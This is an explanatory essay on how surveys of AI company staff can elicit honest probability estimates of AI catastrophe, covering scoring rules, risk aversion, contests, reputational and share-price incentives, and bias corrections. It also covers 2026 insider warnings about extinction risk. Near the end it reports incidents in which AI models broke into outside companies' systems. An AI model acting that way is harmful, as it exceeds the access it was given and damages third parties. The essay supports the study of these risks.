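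Those answers date from late 2023, but newer surveys show the same gap. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that AI researchers gave a mean probability of 10.9% and a median of 1.1% that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2025. For 2030, the mean was 22.8% and the median was 10%. The gap narrows as the answers approach 50%, and for 2060 the median is slightly higher than the mean. Probabilities can't go below zero, so when most answers are near zero, a few high ones pull the mean above the median.

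The median was also higher than the mean in Kestin and Soares's March 2026 survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They polled a self-selected audience of 89 people at a Harvard event about a book on extinction risk from AI. After the event, the mean estimate of the risk was 56.9% and the median answer was in the 60–80% range.

Suppose 12 employees put a risk at 1% and four put it at 40%. The median is 1% and the mean is 10.75%. The median is the better summary if the four are alarmists, but if they are the four who ran the safety tests, it leaves out the most important information in the survey. But a single employee who switches from 1% to 100% raises the mean by more than six points. Averages of speed-up factors are even more sensitive to extreme answers because a factor has no upper limit. The average of about 12 times from Anthropic's informal polls could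 come from nearly everyone saying 12, or from nine in ten saying 5 and one in ten saying 75.

Squared loss does give one argument for the mean. By the algebra used in the proof, the average of the respondents' squared losses equals the squared loss of their average report plus the variance of the reports. Whatever happens, the average report therefore scores at least as well as a randomly picked respondent does on average. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, generalise this by matching each proper score to a way of combining forecasts. The logarithmic score goes with averaging the logarithms of the odds. In their example, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The plain average is 35%, the logarithmic version is about 31% and the median is 25%. The squared loss of the plain average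 is 0.065 lower than the average squared loss of the three models, whether or not the hurricane hits.

### Averaging does not pool evidence

A group average can beat a random respondent and still be far from the best estimate. Suppose two employees share a 10% prior and each watches a different safety test. Each learns of an incident that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming, so each correctly reports 25%. The mean, median and logarithmic average of their reports are all 25%. But the two incidents together multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by three twice, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%.

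The 1,000 situations from earlier give the same result. The catastrophe is coming in 100 of them, and both tests turn up an incident in 36 of those (60% of 60%). It is not coming in the other 900, and both tests turn up an incident in 36 of those too (20% of 20%). So when both tests turn up an incident, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, although neither employee believes that and neither has made a mistake. The scoring elicited what each employee actually believes, but the surveyor still gets the wrong number by averaging their answers.

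The surveyor's mean squared error over all 1,000 situations is about 0.083 using one employee's reports, 0.080 using the average of both employees' reports, and 0.075 using both employees' evidence properly combined. Averaging achieves only about 40% of the error reduction possible from adding the second employee's evidence.

Combining the reports properly requires knowing how the evidence overlaps. If both employees had heard of the same incident, 25% would be the right answer. Neyman and Roughgarden note that a full Bayesian treatment has to account for every dependence between the experts and is computationally intractable in general. Staff at one company probably share most of their evidence, since they use the same models and read the same internal reports. If 16 employees all reported 25% from a 10% prior, treating their evidence as independent would put the odds in favor of catastrophe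 at almost five million to one. The surveyor can narrow the range by also asking respondents which incidents and test results they based their numbers on.

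## Staff who avoid risk, compete for a prize or guard a reputation

Squared loss elicits the mean from a risk-neutral respondent, who is indifferent between losing $10 for certain and facing a 1% chance of losing $1,000. Many people are risk-averse and would rather lose the $10. Such a respondent does best by reporting something other than their belief, even if the payment is their only stake in the answer.

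### Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function u(m), the value a person places on having m dollars in total. For a risk-averse person each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the slope u′(m) falls as m rises. Suppose a respondent believes an event has probability p and receives a fixed sum minus b times the squared loss. They will have m₁ dollars in total if the event happens and m₀ if it does not, and they want to maximise

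p × u(m₁) + (1 − p) × u(m₀)

Raising the report r slightly raises m₁ at the rate 2b(1 − r) and lowers m₀ at the rate 2br. At the best report the gain and the loss balance, which gives

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × u′(m₁) / u′(m₀)

A risk-averse respondent reports the odds they believe, multiplied by the ratio of a dollar's value to them if the event happens to its value if it doesn't. A respondent who reports less than 50% will be poorer if the event happens, so this ratio is above 1 and the report is higher than what they believe. Reports above 50% are too low for the same reason. Reporting exactly 50% is safe because the payment is the same either way.

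A common choice of utility function is the logarithm, whose slope is 1/m. If the payment is 1 minus the squared loss and the respondent has no other money, then m₁ = r(2 − r) and m₀ = 1 − r², and the condition becomes

r²(2 − r) / ((1 − r)²(1 + r)) = p / (1 − p)

If this respondent believes the catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, their best report is 13.8%. With a payment scale of $1,000, reporting 13.8% instead of 4% lowers their average payment by about $9.50, but they receive $256 instead of $78 if the catastrophe happens.

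Everyone at an AI company has money besides the scoring payment. The table shows the best report for a respondent with logarithmic utility when the fixed sum and b are both $1,000.

| Other wealth | Believes 1% | Believes 4% | Believes 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
| $1,000 | 1.9% | 6.8% | 29.7% |
| $10,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 25.9% |
| $100,000 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 25.1% |

The distortion from a $1,000 payment is negligible for anyone with savings, but it returns if the surveyor raises the payment to strengthen the incentive. At the $62,500 scale, a respondent who believes the probability is 4% loses an average of $100 by reporting zero. With $100,000 of other wealth, that respondent should report about 5.9%.

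Risk aversion pulls the report of a speed-up factor towards whichever extreme would cause the largest loss. The respondent who puts probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on factors of 1, 2 and 4 has a mean of 1.83. If they have logarithmic utility and a total of 10b before the penalty, their best report is exactly 2. Risk aversion does not shift the report when the belief is symmetric around its mean, because the large losses on either side balance.

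### Adjusting the payment

A surveyor who knew the respondent's utility function could cancel the distortion. If utility is exponential, u(m) = −e^(−θm), where θ measures risk aversion, the surveyor pays −(1/θ) × ln(1 + squared loss), plus any fixed sum. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the respondent's expected utility falls in proportion to the expected squared loss, and they do best by reporting μ. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, November 2026) characterises every rule that works for such a person. As in Savage's theorem, the rules come from tangent lines to a curve, but the curve bends the other way and the lines give e^(−θ × payment) instead of the payment.

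The surveyor has to get θ right. If they offer the payment above to someone who is indifferent to risk and believes the chance is 4%, that person's best report is 2.1%. Liu and Saona also find that, apart from some freedom when the respondent claims certainty, only two kinds of cash payment work for every θ. One pays the same whatever the respondent reports. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the respondent called more likely occurs, and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. The second kind tells the surveyor only which side of 50% the belief is on, which is also all that Anthropic learned in February from the answer "<50% chance".

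They also look for a rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research that takes effort when payments have a floor and a ceiling. For a given outcome, one such rule pays the same for every report on the same side of the prior. A respondent with a 10% prior would then have a good reason to find out whether the risk was above 10%. If they found that it was, they would have no reason to report 25% instead of 15%.

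### Paying in lottery tickets

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids the need to know θ by offering a fixed prize and making the chance of winning depend on accuracy. After the outcome is known, the surveyor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared loss is below that number. A respondent with a squared loss of 0.3 therefore wins 70% of the time. Their overall chance of winning is 1 minus their expected squared loss, which is highest at r = μ. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, risk aversion doesn't change which report is best, and anyone who prefers winning should report honestly.

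The lottery doesn't make the incentive stronger. The respondent who believes 4% has a 96.16% chance of winning if they report 4% and a 96% chance if they report zero, a difference worth the same $1.60 as before on a $1,000 prize. For a speed-up factor, the surveyor also needs a ceiling on the squared loss. If answers and outcomes run from 1 to 10, the ceiling is 81, and someone who believes 3 and reports 2 lowers their chance of winning by only 1.2 percentage points.

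The prize must also be worth as much after a catastrophe as without one. Suppose an employee has $1 million, mostly in company shares, and would have $100,000 left after the catastrophe. With logarithmic utility, a $1,000 prize would be worth about ten times as much to them after the catastrophe. The forecast then works as insurance, and an employee who believes the risk is 4% does best by reporting about 29%. If money would be useless afterwards, they do best by reporting zero. In an earlier version of the article, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), Hossain and Okui acknowledge the problem and cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve it unless the surveyor knows the person's utility function completely.

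The earlier version also describes two experiments. In one, 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan saw how many balls of each colour an urn contained and stated the probability of drawing a particular colour, once under each payment rule. The root mean squared error was about 10 percentage points with the lottery and 13 with squared-error payments. More risk-averse students shaded their answers further towards 50% under squared-error payments, but not under the lottery. In the other, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated the earnings of imaginary companies. Their beliefs about the earnings should have been symmetric, and the two rules did equally well, as the theory predicts in that case. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the urn result with different people facing each rule.

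### When people see the incentives

Both of Hossain and Okui's groups knew how their payment worked, so their experiments can't show whether that knowledge helped. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it would pick red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Participants had to report that chance to compete for an $8 prize under the lottery rule. Everyone read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning.

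One group also saw the exact chance of winning that each answer would give them. This group reported a false number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the group that did not see these chances. In the informed group, 15% told the truth in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the others. When the true chance was not 50%, more than half of the informed group's false reports lay between the truth and 50%.

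The chances shown on the screen make hedging look attractive. A respondent who believes 4% and reports 14% raises their chance of winning from 8% to 26% if there is a catastrophe, and lowers it from 99.8% to 98.0% if there isn't. Given their own beliefs, this reduces their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. One participant explained that answering 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%. Danz and colleagues also had people choose between pairs of lotteries without asking for any belief, and most still failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance.

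Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports. The squared-error payment did about as badly in an online version, where 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the figures and 25.6% when they didn't. So the lottery fixes a real problem in the theory, but that problem is probably not the main reason people misreport when the stakes are small. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the wider literature and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

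The shading can hide differences between groups. In another experiment by Danz and colleagues, people estimated their chance of coming first among four people in an adding task. Women's estimates were 15 percentage points lower than those of men who had performed equally well, but among people who saw the payment figures the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A company comparing its safety testers with its other staff could miss a real disagreement in the same way.

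A surveyor can truthfully tell respondents that honesty gives them the best chance of winning the prize, describe the procedure in words and leave out the table of payoffs. In that version, 24.5% of reports were false. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending an incentive that works best when people don't look at it closely. AI company staff could also work out the table for themselves, although the calculator most helped people who were good at reflective reasoning. The experiment tested no probability below 20%, and the pull towards 50% was stronger at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%.

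### Why "best score wins" distorts reports

A contest is cheaper than paying everyone, and Google's Prophit market announced its winners. But a respondent who wants to win cares about squared loss only as a means of beating the others.

Suppose two employees believe the risk of catastrophe is 4% and 2%, and a prize goes to whoever has the smaller squared loss. If both report honestly, the first employee wins only if the catastrophe happens, which they think has a 4% chance. If the first employee reports 1% instead, they win whenever it doesn't happen, which they think has a 96% chance. The second employee then has the same reason to report less than 1%. Witkowski and colleagues give a similar example with beliefs of 80% and 90%.

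With more contestants, an employee can improve their chance of winning by giving a different forecast from everyone else. Suppose 15 of 16 employees report zero. If the last one also reports zero, they all tie, and each has a 6.25% chance of the prize. With any higher report, the last employee wins alone if the catastrophe happens and loses otherwise. An employee who thinks the catastrophe is 10% likely should therefore report a positive number, and 1% and 100% are equally good. The surveyor learns only that this person's belief is above 6.25%.

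Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of a high rank. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games modelled what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them, and about 17% of the time by distorting two answers. The gain from distorting one answer shrank considerably after about ten questions.

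Contests also discourage staff from sharing the evidence behind their forecasts, which a surveyor needs to combine their reports properly. According to Sempere and Lawsen, a $50,000 tournament on AI progress drew so few forecasts in its first round that its organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. Sempere and Lawsen also report that one leading forecaster admitted commenting less when there was prize money.

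### Hedging by the best forecaster

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that when one contestant is much better informed than the rest, honesty is not the best strategy even over many questions, contrary to a common assumption.

A simple case shows why. On every question in a contest, an insider knows which answer is less likely and that it has a 30% chance. The rivals know nothing and report 50%, so their average loss is always 0.25. If the insider reports r for the less likely answer, and that answer turns out to be right on a share f of the questions, their average loss is

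f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r²

The insider's average loss is below 0.25 exactly when f, the share of questions with surprises, is below (r + 1/2)/2, halfway between the insider's report r and 50%. An honest insider, who reports 30%, wins if there are surprises on fewer than 40% of the questions, and one who hedges by reporting 40% wins if there are surprises on fewer than 45%. The hedger wins whenever the honest insider would have won, and sometimes when the honest insider would have lost. Against one rival, with a coin toss to settle ties, hedging raises the insider's chance of winning from 75% to 85% over ten questions, and from 98.3% to 99.9% over a hundred.

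More questions shrink the gain from misreporting but never eliminate it. The proof by Monroe and colleagues covers rivals who are only roughly honest. It requires at least 21 questions and a large enough gap in knowledge, though the required gap shrinks as the number of questions grows. They conclude that no stable arrangement exists in which everyone reports nearly honestly. Like a basketball team running down the clock to protect a lead, the insider gives up expected points to make the result more certain. In a company contest, the employee with the best evidence about a danger would have a reason to water down their forecast.

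Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants are nearly truthful if each is unsure what the other will report, the difference between their scores varies enough by chance, and neither is a strong favourite. In the extended version, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) put the acceptable chance of winning at very roughly 20% to 80%. In that range, each extra point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so maximising the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. But with many questions the better forecaster pulls ahead and the conditions fail. With three or more contestants, each must beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled forecasters to exaggerate. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the strongest reasons to misreport.

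### Event lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. There are only finitely many possible winners and infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must do equally well. Their remedy is to draw the winner at random, with odds that depend on the scores. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning is

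1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared loss. These chances are never negative and add up to 1. A contestant can't affect the others' scores, so they maximise their chance by maximising their own expected score, and their best report is μ. Because there is only one prize, risk aversion doesn't matter either.

The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins. In a contest among 16 employees, even a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all completely wrong has a 12.5% chance of winning. An employee who believes a risk is 4% but reports zero lowers their chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points. With a $16,000 prize, that is an expected loss of $1.60, the same as if the surveyor had offered each of the 16 a separate $1,000 lottery.

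With many questions, the surveyor can hold one such lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent, the chance of choosing the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as their number grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as contestants believe that nothing they learn about one question bears on another. Employees of one company who forecast related results for the same model are unlikely to believe this.

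### Wanting to look able

An employee can care about seeming to be a good forecaster even without a prize, because managers decide who gets promoted and may remember who raised a false alarm. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied such forecasters in 2006. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) describes the experts in that work as differing in ability and choosing their forecasts to influence how a market judges them.

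This can suppress a warning. Suppose, for example, that everyone agrees the chance of a serious incident is 10%. Each employee sees a private sign pointing towards an incident or away from it. The sign is right 90% of the time for able employees and 50% of the time for the others. Half the staff are able, and nobody knows who. An employee whose sign points to an incident should put its probability at about 21%, while one whose sign points away should put it at 4.5%.

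A manager who takes reports at face value will put the chance that an employee is able at 64% if the sign they report turns out to be right and 17% if it turns out to be wrong. An employee who has seen the warning can expect the manager's estimate to average 26% if they report 21%, and 54% if they report 4.5%, because there will probably be no incident. So they hide the warning. Everyone else has the same reason to hide it, and a manager who understands this learns nothing from a report of 4.5%.

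Squared loss discourages hiding the warning, but only weakly. At a payment scale of $1,000, reporting 4.5% instead of 21% costs the employee about $26 on average. Hiding the warning is still worthwhile if the employee would pay more than about $92 to change their manager's belief from certainty that they lack ability to certainty that they have it. Most people would pay far more than that for a promotion.

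Deb and colleagues ask how an employer should test such forecasters. Their example is a politician who watches an election forecaster's predictions over a campaign before deciding whether to hire the forecaster. If the employer could see the forecaster's private evidence, consistency would be a useful sign of ability, because good evidence tends to keep favoring the same outcome. But anyone can report consistently, so an employer who rewards consistency will get it from everyone. Among tests that don't involve chance, the best is to ask for one prediction at a well-chosen time and hire the forecaster if it comes true. Asking too late would not distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, since by then both would have learned the answer.

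The test uses only which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely, so it is useless for catastrophes, where almost everyone will say "no" and be right. The point about consistency still applies to repeated staff surveys. If the surveyor can see each person's earlier answers, an employee who said 2% in February and now believes 10% may keep reporting 2% for fear of looking unreliable.

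## Staff with a stake in how the forecast is received

Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, and most care about its products, their colleagues or what AI will do to the world. A published risk forecast can affect all of these, so an employee may want the published figure to be high or low whatever they believe. The proof that squared loss elicits the mean assumes that nothing except the score depends on the report. This assumption probably fails more often than any other for AI company staff.

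### The best report with an outside stake

A respondent with an outside stake V(r), measured in dollars, does best by choosing the r that maximises the stake minus the expected cost of the misreport:

V(r) − b × (r − μ)²

If the respondent raises the report slightly, the outside stake changes at the rate V′(r), the slope of V at r, and the expected penalty changes at the rate 2b(r − μ). At the best report the two rates are equal, so

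r = μ + V′(r) / (2b)

The last term is the bias, which doubles if the stake doubles and halves if the payment scale doubles. Any stake that varies with the report produces some bias, however small the stake, because under squared loss a slight misreport barely lowers the expected payment. If the formula gives a probability below 0% or above 100%, the respondent reports the nearest allowed value.

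If V is a straight line, the bias is the same number of percentage points for every belief. A bias of −3 points hardly matters when it turns 50% into 47%, but it also turns 4% into 1%, a quarter of the risk the respondent believes in.

### An example with shares

In this invented example, a respondent holds $1 million of shares in the company. The company surveys 16 employees, including the respondent, and publishes the average of their risk estimates. Every 10-point rise in that average lowers the share price by 1% of its starting value, so a rise from 0 to 100% would cost the respondent $100,000. The respondent's own report makes up a sixteenth of the average, so raising it from 0 to 100% costs them $6,250, or $62.50 a point. The slope V′(r) is −6,250.

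At a payment scale of $1,000, the bias is −6,250/2,000 = −3.125, or −312.5 percentage points, so everyone reports zero. Someone who believes 4% gives up $1.60 of expected score by reporting zero and avoids a $250 loss on their shares. Even someone certain of a catastrophe would give up $1,000 by reporting zero and avoid a $6,250 loss.

| Payment scale b | Bias in points | Report if belief is 4% | Report if belief is 25% | Report if belief is 50% |
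|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −312.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | −31.25 | 0 | 0 | 18.75% |
| $31,250 | −10 | 0 | 15% | 40% |
| $62,500 | −5 | 0 | 20% | 45% |
| $312,500 | −1 | 3% | 24% | 49% |

Holding the bias to one percentage point requires a payment scale of $312,500. To ensure that no respondent ends up owing it money, the company has to offer each one $312,500 and deduct the penalty from that. For 16 people that is $5 million, and the company will pay out nearly all of it if there is no catastrophe. Surveying more people doesn't reduce the total, because with 160 respondents, for example, each has a tenth of the influence on the average and needs a tenth of the payment scale.

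Publishing the median would help in some cases. In the earlier case, 12 employees believe 1% and four believe 40%. If the company publishes the average, each of the four can save $2,500 by reporting zero. If it publishes the median, none of them can change the 1% figure on their own, so their shares give them no reason to lie. The public then doesn't learn about the four high answers, but the company does. The four may also care about what the company does with their answers, which could give them a different reason to lie.

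Real employees would not all report zero, because most people dislike misleading others. If this dislike grows with the square of the misreport, as the penalty does, and a respondent would give up $500 rather than misreport by ten points, the dislike has the same effect as adding $50,000 to the payment scale. The respondent's bias in the share example is then about 6.3 points if the survey pays nothing and about 6.1 points if it pays on a $1,000 scale, so a payment that small reduces the bias very little.

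### Stakes that depend on a decision

An employee may care less about the published number than about what the company does with it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier points out that someone in this position gains from a misreport only if it changes the decision.

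Suppose a company will delay a model if an employee's forecast is above 10%, and the delay would cost that employee a bonus. Here V is flat except for a drop at 10%, so the slope formula doesn't apply, and the employee's choice is between reporting honestly and reporting 10%. An employee whose honest forecast μ is above 10% can avoid the delay by reporting 10%, which lowers their expected payment by b × (μ − 0.10)². If b is $1,000, a $10 bonus is enough to make everyone with an honest forecast between 10% and 20% report 10%, and an $810 bonus is enough for everyone above 10%. Respondents below the threshold report honestly, so a cluster of answers right at 10% would be a warning sign of misreporting.

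The company could keep the threshold secret, but Boutilier notes that this only weakens the incentive to misreport, because the expert can still guess. If the employee thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%, the expected value of the $10 bonus falls steadily as the forecast rises, with a slope of −50. The bias is then 2.5 points, compared with up to ten when the threshold is known. However, employees who believe the risk is low now have a reason to understate it too.

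### Which way the stakes push

Share value, release dates and loyalty give employees reasons to report a low risk. The financial stakes can be large. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing an offering that valued it at more than $1 trillion. Loyalty can multiply a financial stake. In the share example, an employee who cared as much about the other 15 respondents' shares as about their own would have a stake of $100,000 per unit instead of $6,250. Employees may also want to avoid a follow-up conversation like those Anthropic held with some respondents to its February survey.

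Other employees have reasons to report a high risk. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development. A signer may hope that an alarming survey result will help bring about a slowdown. An employee might also think that a reputation for building dangerously powerful AI attracts attention and investment to their company.

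People who want a slowdown mostly want it because they think the risk is high, and people who think the risk is low have less reason to resist the incentive their shares give them to understate it. If so, staff who think the risk is high report too high, staff who think it is low report too low, and the survey exaggerates how much they disagree. Owning shares probably gives staff an incentive to overstate speed-up factors, since a company that says AI has tripled its research speed sounds like a good investment.

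### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, several AI researchers said publicly how dangerous they thought their field was. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that employees are more worried the more senior they are.

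OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at the company, wrote about asking for the first time whether things were moving too fast, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

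Two researchers left Google DeepMind and then publicly warned about AI. Bilal Chughtai said that it could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent this could be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). He wanted AI companies to coordinate instead of racing, according to Newtalk's *Google前研究員也發聲 警告AI恐消滅全人類* (2026). Josh Engels said that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

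Some critics regard such warnings as marketing. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports their claim that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, wrote on X that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

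Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they say to the press, but that he hears them express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), in Scientific American, describes Hubinger's reply as a move that no public relations team would have approved.

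In the formula's terms, the critics think V′ is positive, which would make publicly stated risks higher than insiders believe, while Coxon thinks V′ is negative for senior staff talking to the press. The sign has a large effect on reports. If a 10-point rise in the published risk raised the share price by 1% instead of lowering it, everyone in the share example would report 100% at a payment scale of $1,000. Both views could be right about different people, since a company's lobbying doesn't show why a particular researcher resigned.

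There is some evidence that the staff are candid. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger's figure is close to what people with less to gain have said. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who works for neither company, called a 10% risk within a decade "not unreasonable", according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers found medians of 5% to 10%, though its questions had no ten-year limit. Marks's remark about seniority is harder to interpret because senior staff know more but probably also own more shares, and the critics think alarm makes those shares more valuable.

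A surveyor can't infer the staff's average bias from any of this, because only a handful of people out of thousands chose to speak, and they are likely to be the most worried or the most willing to take a risk. Sincere people can also be wrong. The security researcher Artem Dinaburg told Hall that the incidents so far, in which models broke into outside companies' systems, have generally been security incidents, and he suggested starting with better security practices. He and Coxon disagree about what the evidence means, and paying people to be honest would not settle that.

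### Correcting a known bias

A surveyor who knows the respondents' stakes can correct for the bias. In the share example with a payment scale of $62,500, every answer is five points too low, so the surveyor adds five points to each. Respondents who expect this have no reason to shade further, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change what an extra point costs them. They would also lose by not shading, because the surveyor would read an honest 25% as 30%. The expert and the surveyor therefore adjust to each other only once, not repeatedly as in Savage's escalator.

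Each respondent gives up about $156 of expected score by shading the forecast five points, without misleading anyone. The same happens in a well-known accounting model by Fischer and Verrecchia, which Nguyen (2015) describes in *Reporting Bias*. A manager privately learns the company's earnings and can report a different figure, at a cost proportional to the square of the distortion. If investors know exactly how much the manager wants to raise the share price, they correct for the distortion completely, and the manager would be better off unable to distort the report.

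Subtraction fails once reports reach zero. At a payment scale of $62,500, someone who believes 4% and someone who believes 1% both report zero, so the surveyor learns only that each believes 5% or less. At $1,000 everyone reports zero, and subtraction can't recover anyone's belief. This is a serious problem for catastrophe questions, where many honest answers are low.

### Correcting an unknown bias

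Usually the surveyor has only a rough idea of each respondent's stake. Suppose that beliefs and biases both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. The surveyor's best estimate of what the respondent believes is then

m + σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (r − m − β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- r is the number the respondent reported.
- m is the surveyor's best guess at the respondent's belief μ before seeing the report.
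- σ² is the variance of μ around m, which measures how unsure the surveyor was about the belief.
- β is the average bias, the amount by which people in the respondent's position overstate their beliefs. It is negative if they understate them.
- τ² is the variance of the bias around β, which measures how unsure the surveyor is about this respondent's stake.

Before seeing the report, the surveyor expects it to be m + β, so r − m − β is the surprise in the report. Part of the surprise comes from the respondent's belief and part from their stake, and the surveyor should attribute the fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) to the belief. If τ is zero, the fraction is 1 and the formula reduces to simple subtraction, r − β. If τ is much larger than σ, the fraction is close to zero and the surveyor should give the report almost no weight.

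Another example with invented figures concerns a speed-up factor. The surveyor expects a respondent to believe 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Employees overstate the factor by 0.4 on average, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. A respondent reports 3.5, which is 0.6 higher than the 2.9 the surveyor expected. The surveyor attributes half of that difference to the belief and estimates the belief at 2.8. If the surveyor had known that this person's bias was exactly 0.4, the estimate would have been 3.1. The surveyor's remaining error has a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.5 before the survey and zero if the surveyor knew the bias.

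Raising the payment scale b also helps, because the bias is V′/(2b). Doubling b halves both β and τ. With b doubled in the example, the surveyor would attribute 80% of any surprise to the belief, and the remaining error would fall to about 0.22.

Averaging over many respondents also helps if their stakes differ at random, since their biases partly cancel. It doesn't reduce uncertainty about β, which is the same for every respondent. A surveyor who doesn't know whether investors punish or reward alarm is as uncertain about β with 1,600 respondents as with 16. The formula also assumes that the bias is unrelated to the belief. If the most worried employees exaggerate the most, the surveyor should move extreme answers further towards the middle than the formula does.

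Respondents may also distort less if they know that the surveyor discounts surprising answers. In the Fischer and Verrecchia model, which accounts for this, a respondent who cares about the surveyor's corrected estimate rather than the raw report shrinks their bias in proportion to k, the weight the surveyor gives to surprises. The weight must then satisfy k = σ²/(σ² + k²τ²), where τ² is now the variance the bias would have if the surveyor took reports at face value. In the speed-up example, k rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and the remaining error falls from about 0.35 to 0.28.

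### When an insider can earn trust

Other forecasters can sometimes work out what a person with a known stake believes. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues analyse a prediction market with two traders, where the first gains from a high final forecast. Their example is a vaccine maker betting on the severity of a flu season, when the government will use the forecast to decide how many doses to buy. If everyone knows about this stake, a company with evidence of a severe season may be able to prove it by betting more aggressively than its evidence justifies, so that a company with weaker evidence would lose too much money by copying it. The forecast can then reflect all the evidence. But the market also has stable outcomes in which the first trader's evidence stays hidden. Chen and colleagues prove that the first trader's bets can't fully reveal its evidence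 when the other trader isn't sure whether the stake exists and it would be large if it did.

This kind of proof works only if the scoring payments are large enough to deter copying. In the share example, an employee with reassuring test results would have to report a number so low that a worried colleague would not copy it. At a payment scale of $1,000, no number is low enough. A colleague who believes the risk is 25% gives up only $62.50 in expected payment by reporting zero, and saves $1,250 if readers then take their belief to be 5%.

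Chen and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson and others in which half the traders received extra money for high prices. Those traders tried to push prices up, but prices stayed accurate because the other traders compensated by accepting lower prices. The other traders knew that some people had this incentive, but not who. In a staff survey nobody trades against the biased respondents, so the surveyor has to do all the correcting.

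### Paying for the stake

Boutilier proposes that the decision maker cancel the expert's stake by paying any proper score minus the value to the expert of the decision that follows. The expert's total gain is then the proper score, so the expert does best by reporting honestly. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

For the share example, this means paying each respondent an extra $6,250 × r. Someone who reports 4% receives $250, which exactly offsets the share value they lose by reporting it. Honest reporting is then optimal even at a payment scale of $1,000. If all 16 respondents believe 4%, the extra payments total $4,000, which is far cheaper than putting $5 million at stake to outweigh the same incentive.

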